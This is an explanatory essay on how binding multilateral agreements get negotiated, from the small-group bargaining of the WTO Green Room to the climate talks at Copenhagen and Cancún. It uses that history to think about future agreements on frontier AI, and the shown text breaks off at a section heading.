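# Where binding international agreements are negotiated, and what that means for agreements on frontier AI

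## How a small-group text becomes a binding agreement

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement among several states that is binding under international law. Its text normally goes for approval to a plenary, the formal meeting of all the members of an organisation or conference. Delegates usually work out the difficult passages beforehand, in corridors, over meals and in closed meetings of two to about thirty states, and the plenary then adopts or rejects the result. Diplomats in talks on trade, climate, genetically modified organisms and weapons have argued for decades over who gets into those earlier meetings. Governments now face the same dispute over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few states host most of the companies that build such systems, and many more would be affected by whatever those few agreed.

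### From private soundings to entry into force

The climate talks are a well-documented example. The secretariat of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC, 2025) has published a guide for the people who chair its meetings, and the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED) has a handbook for new delegates from the poorest countries, *Becoming a UNFCCC delegate*. In the days before a session, the chair meets negotiating groups and individual states to present a plan and hear any concerns. The opening plenary then adopts an agenda and assigns its items to smaller meetings.

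In those meetings delegates begin by stating positions. The chair then writes a first draft, often from wording that states have emailed in. When this draft replaces the rival proposals as the sole basis for talks, diplomats call it a single negotiating text. Its drafter gains influence, because a state that dislikes a paragraph must now argue for changing it instead of defending its own version. Square brackets mark wording still in dispute. Once delegates settle a paragraph, the chair may declare it "agreed ad ref", which they take to mean that nobody will reopen it while work continues elsewhere in the text. Wording still in brackets goes to smaller groups and sometimes to a meeting of the heads of delegation, one lead negotiator from each state. The resulting text goes to the closing plenary.

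Adoption by the plenary fixes the form and content of the text, according to the United Nations' *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions*, but does not yet bind any state. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) governs the next steps. States usually sign the treaty first. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing shows only that a state is willing to continue the process, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains. The signatory must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. A state gives its binding consent by ratifying the treaty, generally after completing whatever procedures its constitution requires.

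A treaty binds the states that have consented to it once it enters into force. From then on, each party must perform it in good faith and cannot plead its domestic law as an excuse. The negotiators choose the conditions for entry into force. If they set none, every state that took part in drawing up and adopting the treaty must consent before it starts, which gives each of them a veto, so large treaties normally set a threshold. The climate convention needed 50 ratifications and had them within two years. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 needed 55, and these had to include industrialised countries with at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. It entered into force in February 2005, and the United States never ratified it. An emissions threshold lets large emitters delay or block a treaty's entry into force after negotiations have ended. The Vienna Convention itself dates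 from May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980.

States often prefer to make a political commitment instead, which is a declaration or understanding that they say they will follow but that is not law. A document's title does not settle which kind it is, since the Vienna Convention counts any written agreement between states as a treaty if international law governs it. The intention to create legal obligations matters more, and the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) lists it among the elements of an agreement that UN members must register with the UN Secretariat. A political commitment needs no ratification and can take effect the day leaders announce it, and a government can drop it without breaking the law.

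A statement that a chair issues on their own responsibility carries even less weight. Before the 2026 ministerial conference of the World Trade Organization (WTO), the chair had this option as a fallback in case members could not agree on even a minimal text. According to South Centre's *Implementation of Consensus in MC14 Preparations* (2026), such a statement does not need members' consensus. By contrast, decisions that members take under an existing treaty can create obligations, and they count as binding agreements alongside treaties. The two can also overlap, as when the climate conference adopted the Paris Agreement through an ordinary decision with the treaty in its annex.

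### The formats and who convenes them

Meeting names vary between organisations. The table uses the terms from the climate talks, as UNFCCC and IIED describe them, and adds the WTO's best-known format.

| Format | Who convenes it | Who attends | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenary | President or chair of the body | All members, usually with observers and press | Adopts or refuses a text |
| Contact group | The plenary, on a proposal from the chair or a member | Any member; observers unless a third of members object or its chair closes the meeting | Negotiates one agenda item and sends a draft to the plenary |
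| Informal consultations | The plenary, in the same way | Generally any member; observers unless one member objects | The same, with facilitators in place of chairs |
| "Informal informals" | The parent group or the presiding officer | Mostly the members with a stake in the point; no observers | Repairs a paragraph or breaks a deadlock |
| Chair's consultations | The presiding officer | Selected states or groups, sometimes all | Gathers views and tests ways forward |
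| Friends of the chair | The presiding officer | A small group by invitation | Drafts or brokers a compromise on the hardest points |
| Heads of delegation | The presiding officer | One lead negotiator per member, sometimes with an expert | Gives political direction |
| Bilateral | Either side | Two states or groups, or one of them and the chair | Clarifies positions and tests offers |
| Green Room (WTO) | The Director-General or a conference chair | Up to about 30 members by invitation | Seeks a compromise to put to everyone else |

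Outside the climate talks, diplomats use "informal consultations" more loosely, for any meeting off the formal record where delegates test compromises. A "small group" is any meeting of selected states that works on text meant for the whole membership. Examples include friends-of-the-chair groups and Green Room meetings, which have produced both deals and revolts. Heads-of-delegation meetings are not small groups, because every member takes part.

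In the climate talks' smaller settings, the rules of procedure and the quorum do not apply. The organisers may tell only the invited states when and where to meet, and discussion runs in English without interpreters. The UNFCCC still expects the presiding officer to choose a balanced group, often by asking the negotiating blocs to nominate their own representatives, and to see that the results go back to the parent body. A small group takes no formal decisions. At the next larger meeting the chair asks for a report, and members can then continue from the new text, recommend it for adoption, send the group away to try again or refer the problem to a higher level. All of this is guidance without legal force, so much depends on how the chair behaves. WTO members also repeatedly stressed the need to balance the efficiency of small meetings against transparency and inclusivity at a retreat in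 July 2024, according to the WTO's *Takeaways and Follow-up Suggestions from the 8 July Retreat*.

### Why negotiators leave the plenary

Part of the reason is that the number of bilateral pairs grows much faster than the number of states. Among *n* states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Thirty states make 435 pairs, and the 166 members of the WTO make 13,695, more than thirty times as many. Meetings can run in parallel, but a delegation with one negotiator can attend only one at a time. At half an hour per counterpart, that negotiator would need fourteen and a half hours to meet 29 counterparts and eighty-two and a half hours to meet 165. The longer round would take almost fourteen days at the six hours of daytime negotiation on the climate talks' official timetable, and it would allow only one conversation with each counterpart, on one subject.

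The formula exaggerates the difficulty, because states bargain in blocs. The climate talks have four main groups with no members in common: the Group of 77 and China, with 134 members; the European Union; the Umbrella Group of other developed countries; and the small Environmental Integrity Group. Four groups make six pairs. But IIED notes that a group has no position where its members disagree. The Group of 77 and China includes both oil exporters and islands at risk from rising seas. On the questions that matter most to its members, the number of separate interests rises again.

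The group is small because of the numbers involved, but it meets in private because much of the negotiation consists of conditional offers, such as accepting inspections if the other side drops a tariff. An offer refused in private lapses, but when an offer is made in public, voters and industries at home hear about the inspections before their negotiators have won a lower tariff in return, and the other side can treat the concession as the new starting point.

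*Open-door or closed-door?* (Stasavage 2004) turns this intuition into a game-theoretic model, in which a representative bargains for constituents who cannot be sure that the representative shares their aims. If they can watch, the representative has a reason to hold a hard line to prove loyalty, even when a compromise would serve them better, and talks fail more often. If they see only the result, the representative has nothing to gain from posturing, but the constituents lose one way of telling a sensible compromise from a sell-out, so the model does not always favor secrecy. Stasavage found support in eighteenth-century disputes about publicity in national parliaments and in the later dispute about opening the EU's Council of Ministers, though these cases don't show how large the effect is. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* (Fingleton and Raith) models constituents who doubt the negotiator's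 skill, and finds that less able negotiators bargain more aggressively in the open to look competent.

Privacy also lets parties find out what the other side wants. *Negotiating Agreement in Politics*, a 2013 report from the American Political Science Association, gives the example of the 1979 settlement between Egypt and Israel. If the two had bargained only over how much border land Israel would keep, any gain for one would have been a loss for the other. But Egypt cared most about sovereignty and Israel about security, so a demilitarised zone under Egyptian sovereignty gave each most of what it wanted. Negotiators find such trades by disclosing their priorities, which hard bargainers avoid doing.

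*Negotiating with your mouth full* (Kleine and Huntington, 2024) presents data from 1990 to 2019 on informal breaks in the Council of the European Union, where national ministers negotiate EU law. As formal meetings opened to the public, ministers used the breaks more, especially lunch, and often discussed controversial subjects there. According to Kleine's earlier draft of the study, each delegation sends one person to lunch, and nobody takes minutes or circulates papers. The use of breaks also varied with concern about Eurosceptic opposition at home. These findings are correlations, and the EU also gained many members in those years, which gave ministers another reason to want smaller meetings. Even so, televising a negotiation's plenary would probably move the bargaining to less public settings. Openness does make a government's position more credible to others, because a government loses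 more by abandoning a position it took on the record.

### Consensus and the cost of exclusion

Private negotiations can harm the states left out of them. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of trade flows in WTO disputes, argues that governments settle more readily in private consultations but can also use that privacy to make deals at other countries' expense. Warren, Mansbridge and colleagues likewise count closed-door meetings among the practices that help democracies act, but concede that such meetings may violate democratic principles.

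The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf supplied the usual terms for this problem, in *Governing in Europe* (1999) and other works. A rule has input legitimacy when people accept it because they, or representatives they recognise, helped make it. It has output legitimacy when people accept it because it solves the problem. A small group gives up some input legitimacy in the hope of gaining more output legitimacy. This is risky because the exclusion is visible at once, while the results may take years. Participation can also affect results. If nobody in the room knows what a poor country's customs service can manage, the rule may fail there for practical reasons. Procedural justice, meaning fairness in representation, treatment, voluntary agreement and transparency, may therefore affect results, a claim that researchers have tested statistically.

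Excluded states have a safeguard when the plenary works by consensus, meaning that it adopts a text without a vote if no member present formally objects. The UN Legal Counsel advised in 2002 that consensus does not require every state to favour every element of a decision. When a delegate complains, UNFCCC tells chairs to ask whether the complaint is a formal objection before they go on. If it is, the chair cannot adopt the text by consensus. The climate talks rely on this method because parties have never agreed on a voting rule, and the WTO is required by treaty to continue its predecessor's consensus practice. Under the Vienna Convention, by contrast, an international conference adopts a treaty by two thirds of the states present and voting unless the same majority chooses another rule. With 166 states voting, it would take 56 to block a text, compared with one under consensus.

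Governments do use this power. A plurilateral agreement binds only the members that choose to join it, but the WTO can add one to its rulebook only by consensus of all its members. A handful of members, including South Africa and Türkiye, kept out an agreement on investment facilitation through February 2025, according to Van den Bossche's *In search of consensus on WTO consensus decision-making*. At that month's meeting, they and a few others also blocked a request from 66 members to add an agreement on electronic commerce. Some trade envoys accuse such states of holding decisions hostage. But envoys told Third World Network, an advocacy organisation, in November 2025 that a large number of members had said they would never agree to change the consensus principle.

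A small delegation will find the veto much harder to use. Its members must be present to object, but climate sessions run many meetings in parallel and often overrun by a day or two, after some delegates have had to fly home. Translations of draft decisions appear shortly before adoption. In IIED's fictional diary of an African negotiator, delegates agree the last text at 4:30 in the morning and have until the closing plenary at 7:00 to read it, consult their capitals and decide whether to stand alone against nearly two hundred governments. By then the text is a package, so objecting to one paragraph also endangers the paragraphs the objector wants. Political scientists writing for APSA observe that states may hold an equal veto even though some lose more than others if the talks fail. Other governments may therefore doubt a threat to block from a poor country that needs the money in the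 package.

Four questions are therefore useful for comparing negotiations. Who was in the room, and which affected states were not? Did a chair, the negotiating blocs, or the most powerful participants choose the group? How did the text get back to everyone else, and did they still have the time and freedom to change it? What became binding, on which states, and when?

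## The WTO and its Green Room

World Trade Organization members take their biggest decisions at ministerial conferences, where their trade ministers normally meet every two years. Between conferences, their ambassadors run the organisation from Geneva through the General Council. "Green Room" began as a nickname for the Director-General's conference room in Geneva. Diplomats now use it for any small meeting like those held in that room, wherever they take place.

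### How the room works

No treaty or rule of procedure determines who is invited to the Green Room. *Green room politics and the WTO's crisis of representation* (Jones, 2009) describes how the Director-General or the conference chair invites up to about 30 members, hoping that a compromise among them will become the basis for a consensus of all members. The convener usually gives the group a draft or a list of open questions. Participants trade concessions across subjects, and nobody keeps an official record. A member that was not invited therefore depends on one that was. *New Faces in the Green Room* (Patel, 2007), a study of developing countries in the WTO, focuses on this problem.

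The convener then reports to the heads of delegation, and the text goes to a formal session for adoption, usually with little time left to object. The programme for the 2026 conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, set aside three hours on the last morning for the heads of delegation and then one hour for the closing session. Naidu (2026), in *MC14 in Yaoundé*, an analysis for South Centre, urged governments to guard against surprise texts by invoking the WTO rule of procedure that members must receive proposals in writing at least twelve hours before the meeting to discuss them.

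Members normally receive a package covering several subjects. The Uruguay Round, the talks of 1986 to 1994 that created the WTO, ended in a "single undertaking", under which each member had to accept almost all of the agreements together. Packages let members trade concessions on one subject for gains on another, but a dispute over one subject can hold up everything else.

### From Seattle to Hong Kong

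Patel reports that fewer than eight participants usually attended the inner group's meetings during the Tokyo Round of the 1970s, held under the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The United States, the European Community, Japan and Canada dominated. Most developing countries accepted this partly because they could opt out of particular agreements. The single undertaking removed that option. By the first WTO ministerial, in Singapore in 1996, the inner consultations had grown to include 34 of 128 members, but the other 94 would now be bound by the results.

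The arrangement broke down in Seattle, where ministers met from 30 November to 3 December 1999 to launch a new round of talks. Charlene Barshefsky, the US Trade Representative, chaired the conference and called restricted meetings to try to save a declaration. Most developing countries were not invited, even when the subject directly affected them. Drafts circulated under the authority of the chair, the Secretariat or small groups of major members, and the wider membership had no chance to go through them line by line, according to Naidu. African ministers announced that they could not join a consensus reached in this way, and a group of Latin American and Caribbean governments protested similarly. The conference ended without a declaration.

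Excluding governments from the Green Room was probably not enough to make the Seattle talks fail. The agenda was also overloaded, and the largest traders disagreed on farm subsidies and other issues. But even if the United States and the European Union had settled their differences, they would still have needed the consent of the governments they had excluded.

The organisers changed their methods for the Doha conference in November 2001. They began reaching out to the groups of developing countries during the preparations in Geneva, and at the conference the chair put individual ministers in charge of particular disputed subjects. These facilitators consulted the delegations concerned and reported to meetings open to all. Patel counts fourteen of the 23 members in the critical inner meetings as developing countries. Patel's list of them has seventeen names, including Switzerland, but developing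 countries were a majority on either count. Some attended for the first time as coordinators of a coalition, with Kenya speaking for the African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) group and Tanzania for the least developed countries. Ministers launched the Doha Round and adopted a declaration on patents and public health that a coalition of developing countries had fought for.

Kai Monheim, who has compared trade and climate talks, treats such choices by organisers as an independent cause of success. Doha is an imperfect test of that view because it took place two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many governments wanted to show they could still cooperate.

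At the 2005 Hong Kong conference, the organisers renamed the Green Room the Chairman's Consultative Group, and it became routine for coalitions to have seats. Egypt represented the African Group, Mauritius the ACP countries, Zambia the least developed countries, Brazil the G-20 and Indonesia the G-33. The G-20 and G-33 are coalitions of developing countries on agriculture. This G-20 is unrelated to the forum of large economies with the same name.

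According to Patel, growing economic weight could explain the new seats for the G-20 and the G-33, whose shares of world output grew quickly because China belonged to both. The shares of the African, ACP and least developed groups hardly changed between 1990 and 2005, yet they gained regular access too. Patel credits the way these groups organised. Members divided up the research and committee work, and coordinators came out of closed meetings to brief the rest. The Secretariat also wanted the coordinators there, since a few of them could speak for dozens of governments. Patel concedes that these causes are hard to separate.

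Small states had a practical reason to pool their efforts. WTO bodies held almost 400 formal and 500 informal meetings in 2001. In 2004, 33 developing countries that had joined the WTO or were applying to join had no permanent representative in Geneva. A mission of three or four people there cost about $340,000 a year. The EU sent 598 people to the Hong Kong ministerial conference, while Burundi, Grenada and several others each sent fewer than four.

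Being represented by a coordinator is still weaker than having a seat. Coalition members may be reluctant to challenge a coordinator whose expertise they rely on, and where the post is fixed, as Brazil's was in the G-20, they cannot give it to another member. An outside power can also try to break the group's position by offering one government aid or trade preferences. Patel found a partial check on coordinators in Hong Kong, where Kenya's minister attended the closed meetings as facilitator for agriculture. Kenya belonged to both the African and the ACP groups, so it could watch how Egypt and Mauritius represented them.

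Jones, writing two years after Patel, still found that Green Rooms tended to favour large and high-income members. The two findings are compatible because the biggest traders attend for themselves every time, whereas a poor country usually attends through a coordinator or because the chair has given its minister a task. Patel also notes that from 2004 much of the most important bargaining moved to a group of six participants (the EU, the United States, Japan, Australia, India and Brazil) or just four of them, without most of the coalitions that had gained entry to the Green Room.

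### A core of seven, and a partial success in 2022

In July 2008 Pascal Lamy, then Director-General, tried to finish the central parts of the Doha Round with about 30 ministers in Geneva. When the larger group stalled, he moved the hardest questions to seven participants: Australia, Brazil, China, the EU, India, Japan and the United States. They worked through most of the list but stopped at a rule that would let developing countries raise tariffs when farm imports surged. India, supported by China, wanted a lower threshold for using the rule than the United States did. The talks collapsed after nine days, before the seven reached cotton, the next item on the list. US cotton subsidies were the main grievance of Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali, none of which was in the group.

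The 2008 talks show the limits of negotiating in a smaller group. Seven participants can explore possible deals faster than thirty, but a smaller group doesn't change what each government can accept at home. It also makes other members' issues depend on a dispute they have no part in.

Later conferences had mixed results. Bali in 2013 produced an agreement on customs procedures, and Nairobi in 2015 produced a decision to end farm export subsidies. Buenos Aires in 2017 ended with only a chair's statement, as Cancún had in 2003.

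The Geneva ministerial of June 2022 adopted the Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, which bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing depleted stocks without efforts to restore them, and for unregulated fishing on the high seas. Ministers reached agreement by leaving out the broader question of subsidies that encourage too many boats and too much fishing. Naidu writes that in Geneva, and at the next ministerial in Abu Dhabi in 2024, decisions on the overall outcome tended to move to meetings among major members while most ministers were busy in scheduled "conversations".

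Members adopted the agreement in five days, but it took more than three years to enter into force, which required acceptance by two thirds of them. It took effect on 15 September 2025 for the members that had accepted it, and others can still join. Negotiators went back to the missing rules, and by late November 2026 the chair of those talks hoped to begin work on a text early in 2027, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026).

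### Yaoundé, March 2026

The ministerial conference in Yaoundé had modest aims. Ministers were to agree on a work plan for reforming the WTO and renew a 1998 moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions. Members have never jointly defined "electronic transmissions", but the term probably covers downloaded books and may cover streamed films.

The organisers relied heavily on small groups, though these were more open than the old Green Room. Each of four sessions on reform split ministers into six parallel groups of perhaps 25 to 30 members, each led by one minister. Delegates could follow the other groups from listening rooms but could not speak there. The results were to be reported to a single plenary. Before the conference, Naidu noticed that the programme provided no place to negotiate the final text and warned that this work would move into restricted meetings.

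The United States, Paraguay, India, Bangladesh and Pakistan came close to blocking the reform declaration, and the Norwegian facilitator then redrafted it to include changes the five had proposed, according to participants who spoke to Third World Network. Early on 29 March, after an all-night session, negotiators had a draft that put a minimal deal on reform within reach. Brazil then blocked the text on the digital duties moratorium, according to diplomatic sources quoted in *WTO talks in Yaounde ends in failure with no significant deals*, an AFP report published by Hürriyet Daily News. Members had made adoption of the reform plan conditional on a deal about digital duties, so the plan was not adopted either.

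Brazil's objection therefore stopped the package, but the United States shares responsibility for the deadlock. Washington arrived wanting a permanent moratorium, then proposed ten years, and on the last day would not accept four years or fewer, according to Kanth's *MC14* (2026), a report for Third World Network. Brazil would accept only two years, the usual interval between ministerials and the customary length of a renewal. The two countries talked for several hours without reaching agreement. A draft by the Jamaican facilitator, Kamina Johnson Smith, would have extended the moratorium to the end of 2030. Most members supported it, and Brazil and Türkiye opposed it, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Digital divide splits another WTO ministerial*.

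Observers also dispute Brazil's motives. AFP's sources said Brazil was protesting the lack of progress on agriculture. Goh (2026), in *MC14 Collapses as U.S. Strategy Derails Yaoundé Negotiations*, lists Brazil's objections to the draft itself: it broke with two-year renewals, left "electronic transmissions" undefined and would limit developing countries' freedom to make their own digital policy. Both accounts could be true, since a government can dislike a text and also use it as leverage. Goh blames the collapse on the US strategy of tying other issues to the moratorium, and reports that Washington made renewing duty-free access for African exports conditional on support for a permanent ban. Goh's claims rest largely on unnamed participants, and Third World Network campaigns for developing countries' interests. The published accounts do agree that the length of the extension was the sticking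 point.

So the final breakdown came in a conversation between two governments, but it hurt other countries. The least developed countries did not get a decision that would have extended their special treatment for a time after they outgrew that status, according to *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*, an analysis by the International Institute for Sustainable Development. A separate moratorium on certain complaints about intellectual property also lapsed, after two members refused even a short extension that Colombia had proposed. Ministers adopted three decisions, on small economies, on food safety and product standards, and on continuing the fisheries talks. They had settled the first two in Geneva before the conference.

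The conference chair attached the unfinished drafts to a summary and sent them back to the General Council. The ban on digital duties expired at the end of March after 28 years. In May, Türkiye joined the members willing to extend it, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *General Council chair outlines next steps to build on momentum from MC14* (2026). But the Council's October meeting also ended without a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. On 30 November the Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told members that substantive talks had not resumed in any negotiating area. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

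### Could the WTO do without small groups?

Critics of the Green Room object both to the insult to those left out and to its effect on the texts. By the time a draft reaches the full membership, they argue, a few governments have chosen the subjects, the wording and the concessions to be traded, and everyone else can only accept the result or wreck it. Naidu adds that governments that opposed an idea may later find it described as "ministerial guidance", although they never agreed to it.

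Defenders of Green Room meetings argue that a consensus among 166 members has to start in a smaller group. If each member spoke for only five minutes, a full meeting would last almost fourteen hours before anyone had replied. Jones thinks so many governments probably could not reach consensus without such small meetings, while accepting that they over-represent rich and large countries. The WTO's history supports the narrower claim that members have found no substitute. The failures in Seattle and in July 2008 are evidence against particular small groups, but every multilateral text the WTO has adopted also went through some kind of informal bargaining.

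Several reformers have therefore tried to make the small group official. In 2000, Jeffrey Schott and Jayashree Watal proposed a 20-member steering committee, with seats allotted by share of world trade and by region. Richard Blackhurst and David Hartridge preferred a consultative board that could not make decisions. In 2005, a panel chaired by Peter Sutherland, a former Director-General, suggested a body of up to 30 senior officials. Members adopted none of these plans. Patel thinks the informal system of coalitions may work better than fixed constituencies like those of the International Monetary Fund, because governments can change alliances from one subject to another.

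Naidu would keep small groups but limit what they may do. Any member interested in the subject could attend without an invitation. Others could listen in, written reports would follow promptly, and any draft would count only as its authors' work until ministers had discussed it in an open meeting. These rules would meet much of the complaint from Seattle. They would have helped less at Yaoundé, where two governments could not agree on a number and a listening room would only have let others follow the disagreement. Naidu's rule that small groups should never finalise text would also be hard to enforce, since nobody can stop two delegations from meeting privately.

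The case for open negotiations is strongest when the countries left out will be bound by the result. The old GATT club could exclude most developing countries from its negotiations because they were often free not to join the resulting agreements. Researchers have also studied 22 trade negotiations to see whether fairer procedures lead to better agreements.

### Agreements among some of the members

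Governments that cannot reach consensus can also make a plurilateral agreement. At the 2017 conference in Buenos Aires, which failed to produce a common declaration, groups of members announced that they would negotiate among themselves on electronic commerce, investment and other subjects. These talks, which became known as the Joint Initiatives, were open to any member, unlike a Green Room, and no member had to accept the result.

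In 2021 one group of WTO members agreed rules to make licensing procedures for service companies simpler and clearer. They needed no new WTO agreement because they wrote the commitments into their own national schedules, the lists of what each member has promised to the others. The groups on electronic commerce and investment face a legal difficulty because they wrote free-standing treaties. Adding these to Annex 4 of the WTO's founding charter, which holds plurilateral agreements, requires the consensus of all members.

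The investment agreement has by far the wider support. It asks governments to publish their rules, simplify their paperwork and cooperate with investors. It does not cover market access, investment protection or lawsuits by investors against states, as Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal explain in St. Martin News Network's *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*. Türkiye withdrew its objection in the opening plenary in Yaoundé, and South Africa had also stopped objecting, which left India as the only opponent. The agreement now has the backing of 131 members, 94 of them developing countries.

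The 66 members in the electronic commerce group, who account for about 70 per cent of world trade, adopted "interim arrangements" in Yaoundé on 28 March to bring their treaty into operation while they continued to seek a place for it in Annex 4. The group's coordinators, Australia, Japan and Singapore, announced the step in *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), published by the Australian foreign ministry. The treaty bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between its parties, so they can keep among themselves the ban that the full conference lost a day later. The United States is not a party. A senior European diplomat quoted in *WTO advances world's first digital trade rules despite opposition* called the agreement a message to India and others that members would go ahead if consensus served only to block them.

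The treaty takes effect 30 days after the 45th acceptance. The group had grown to 67 by the summer, but national procedures are slow. Only in October did Switzerland open a consultation on the agreement, one that runs until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler 2026, *WTO*).

Much of the dispute that followed concerned the use of the WTO's shared institutions. Okonjo-Iweala had agreed to act as depositary, the official who receives and records governments' acceptances, and the group also wanted support from the Secretariat. Several envoys told Third World Network that this appeared to be a "gross violation" of the WTO's charter. At the General Council in July, Pakistan did not dispute the agreement's substance but objected that members had not been consulted about the use of their organisation, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026),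 by the trade journalist Peter Ungphakorn. India asked what legal basis the arrangements had without a consensus among members. Okonjo-Iweala replied that international law allowed the Director-General to certify the agreement and that WTO rules did not forbid it. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that in October the United States argued that the blocked request left the Director-General without authority to act as depositary, and that the EU disagreed.

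India's deeper objection to plurilateral agreements is that they weaken bargaining power. When everything needs consensus, a government that wants cuts in farm subsidies can withhold its consent to digital or investment rules until others offer concessions on farming. If the others can agree those rules separately, they have less reason to make concessions. Supporters reply that a plurilateral agreement places no duties on governments that stay out, and that one government should not be able to stop 131 others from simplifying their own paperwork.

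On the substance of the investment agreement, the supporters have the stronger argument, because it is hard to see what India would lose if other countries improved their administration. India's worry about precedent is harder to dismiss. A series of such agreements could leave farming as the one subject that nobody needs to settle, and most of the concessions on farming would have to come from rich countries.

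The ACP group takes a negative view of plurilateral agreements, yet two thirds of its members have joined the one on investment, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026). On 16 September 2026 India circulated principles for "guardrails" that could govern how such agreements enter the WTO, though experts disagree about whether this is a real change in its position, according to Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026). The guardrails still have to be negotiated, and any rule that made it easier to bring plurilateral agreements into the WTO would itself need a consensus.

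## Climate talks: Copenhagen, Cancún and Paris

Nearly every government belongs to the UN climate convention. Its members meet each year at a Conference of the Parties (COP) and, like WTO members, decide by consensus. The rules stayed the same between 2009 and 2015, but successive hosts organised the bargaining differently, so negotiating formats are easier to compare here than in trade. In Copenhagen in 2009, a few leaders wrote a text that the plenary would not adopt. A year later in Cancún, the plenary adopted much of the same substance, and in Paris in 2015 it adopted a treaty.

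### Copenhagen, 2009

Governments hoped Copenhagen would produce the first comprehensive climate agreement. The Kyoto Protocol limited emissions only from industrialised countries, the United States had stayed out, and the first set of targets ended in 2012. A new agreement would also have to cover the United States, China and the other large emerging economies. More than 115 heads of state and government came to the conference.

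Danish officials had privately written a compromise draft, known as the "Danish text", and shown it to a few governments. *The Guardian* published it in the first week of the Copenhagen conference. Delegates from all the member states had been working on their own drafts for two years, and *The management of multilateral negotiations* (Monheim, 2015) treats the Danish text as an infringement of their right to write the agreement themselves. The leak damaged trust in Connie Hedegaard, the Danish climate minister, who was presiding. Her ministry was also feuding with the prime minister's office, and her chief adviser had resigned a few weeks earlier. Prime Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen took over the chair when the leaders arrived in the second week. He had held office for only a few months and had little experience of such talks.

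From the night of 17 December, about 28 leaders and senior officials worked on a short political text. Besides major powers, the group included Lesotho, which chaired the least developed countries, and Grenada, which chaired the small island states. But the Danes had picked the participants, and about 90 other heads of state and government had no seat. Having a seat did not guarantee influence either. Mark Lynas, who was in the room as an adviser to the Maldives, wrote in *The Guardian* that China's representative insisted on deleting even the 2050 target that rich countries had proposed for themselves.

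The group also disagreed about whether outsiders should check developing countries' emission cuts. On the evening of 18 December, President Barack Obama discussed this with the leaders of Brazil, South Africa, India and China, the BASIC coalition. They settled on "international consultations and analysis" that would respect national sovereignty. Negotiators told Monheim that the five governments argued more constructively in this meeting than delegates had in the main conference. Obama then announced a deal to journalists before most other governments had seen it.

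The twelve-paragraph Copenhagen Accord recognised the case for keeping warming below 2°C, invited countries to list their own emission pledges, and set a goal for rich countries to raise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020. Rasmussen presented it to the plenary at about three in the morning on 19 December and gave delegates an hour to consider it. Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan were among the countries that objected. At one point Rasmussen called for a vote, although the parties had never agreed on a voting rule, and then admitted that he did not know "your rules". Hours later the conference "took note" of the accord, meaning it acknowledged the document without approving it.

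Every major power had supported the Copenhagen Accord. Vegard Tørstad, a researcher at Norway's Fridtjof Nansen Institute, analysed what governments said about the conference and found that negative assessments of its procedures outnumbered positive ones by nearly four to one. Tørstad (2026) argues in *How France Delivered COP21* that the root cause of the failure was procedural, not substantive. That is probably too strong. Better procedure might have won the plenary's approval, but the accord was already much less than the treaty governments had hoped for, and the large emitters had agreed on nothing stronger even among themselves.

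### Cancún, 2010

Mexico, the next host, set out to avoid Denmark's mistakes. President Felipe Calderón settled the rivalry between his ministries early and made the foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, president of the conference. During the year, her team held informal consultations on finance and on monitoring countries' pledges. It also visited governments that had felt ignored in Copenhagen, among them members of ALBA, a left-wing Latin American alliance that included Venezuela, Nicaragua and Bolivia.

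At the conference, ministers from developed and developing countries led consultations on the main disputes. The meetings were still small, but any party could walk in. Mexican officials repeated throughout that there would be "no Mexican text", but on the last day Espinosa released a compromise text under her own authority. Unlike Denmark's draft, it followed a year of consultations and two weeks of open meetings, so most delegates could recognise where it came from. They gave her a standing ovation.

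Bolivia then objected in the closing plenary, arguing that the pledges were far too weak to prevent dangerous warming. Venezuela and Cuba, which had helped block the adoption of the Copenhagen Accord, did not join Bolivia's objection. Espinosa replied that consensus did not give one country a veto, recorded the objection and declared the Cancún Agreements adopted.

By the usual definition of consensus, Espinosa was wrong, since a formal objection blocks it. Presiding officers in the climate talks often suspend the meeting so that the objector and its opponents can "huddle" and find new wording, according to La Viña and Guiao in *Building Consensus in the UNFCCC*. Monheim calls the ruling "borderline" and attributes its success to Espinosa's standing, since 95 per cent of his interviewees, from every coalition, expressed support for her.

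Presidents of later conferences used the same method with less success. In Doha in 2012, the Qatari president adopted a package while Russia was trying to object. In response, Russia blocked the agenda of one of the convention's two permanent negotiating bodies, which lost its entire June 2013 session. Mexico faced little backlash for overruling a small, isolated state, but a larger state can retaliate.

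The Cancún Agreements were conference decisions, not a treaty. Lawyers generally hold that such decisions do not bind states unless the underlying treaty gives them that force. The agreements kept the 2°C limit, the national pledges and the $100 billion goal from Copenhagen, and created the Green Climate Fund to channel some of the money. The main change was that the conference formally adopted this content, over Bolivia's objection, after only taking note of it the year before.

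### How much did the process matter?

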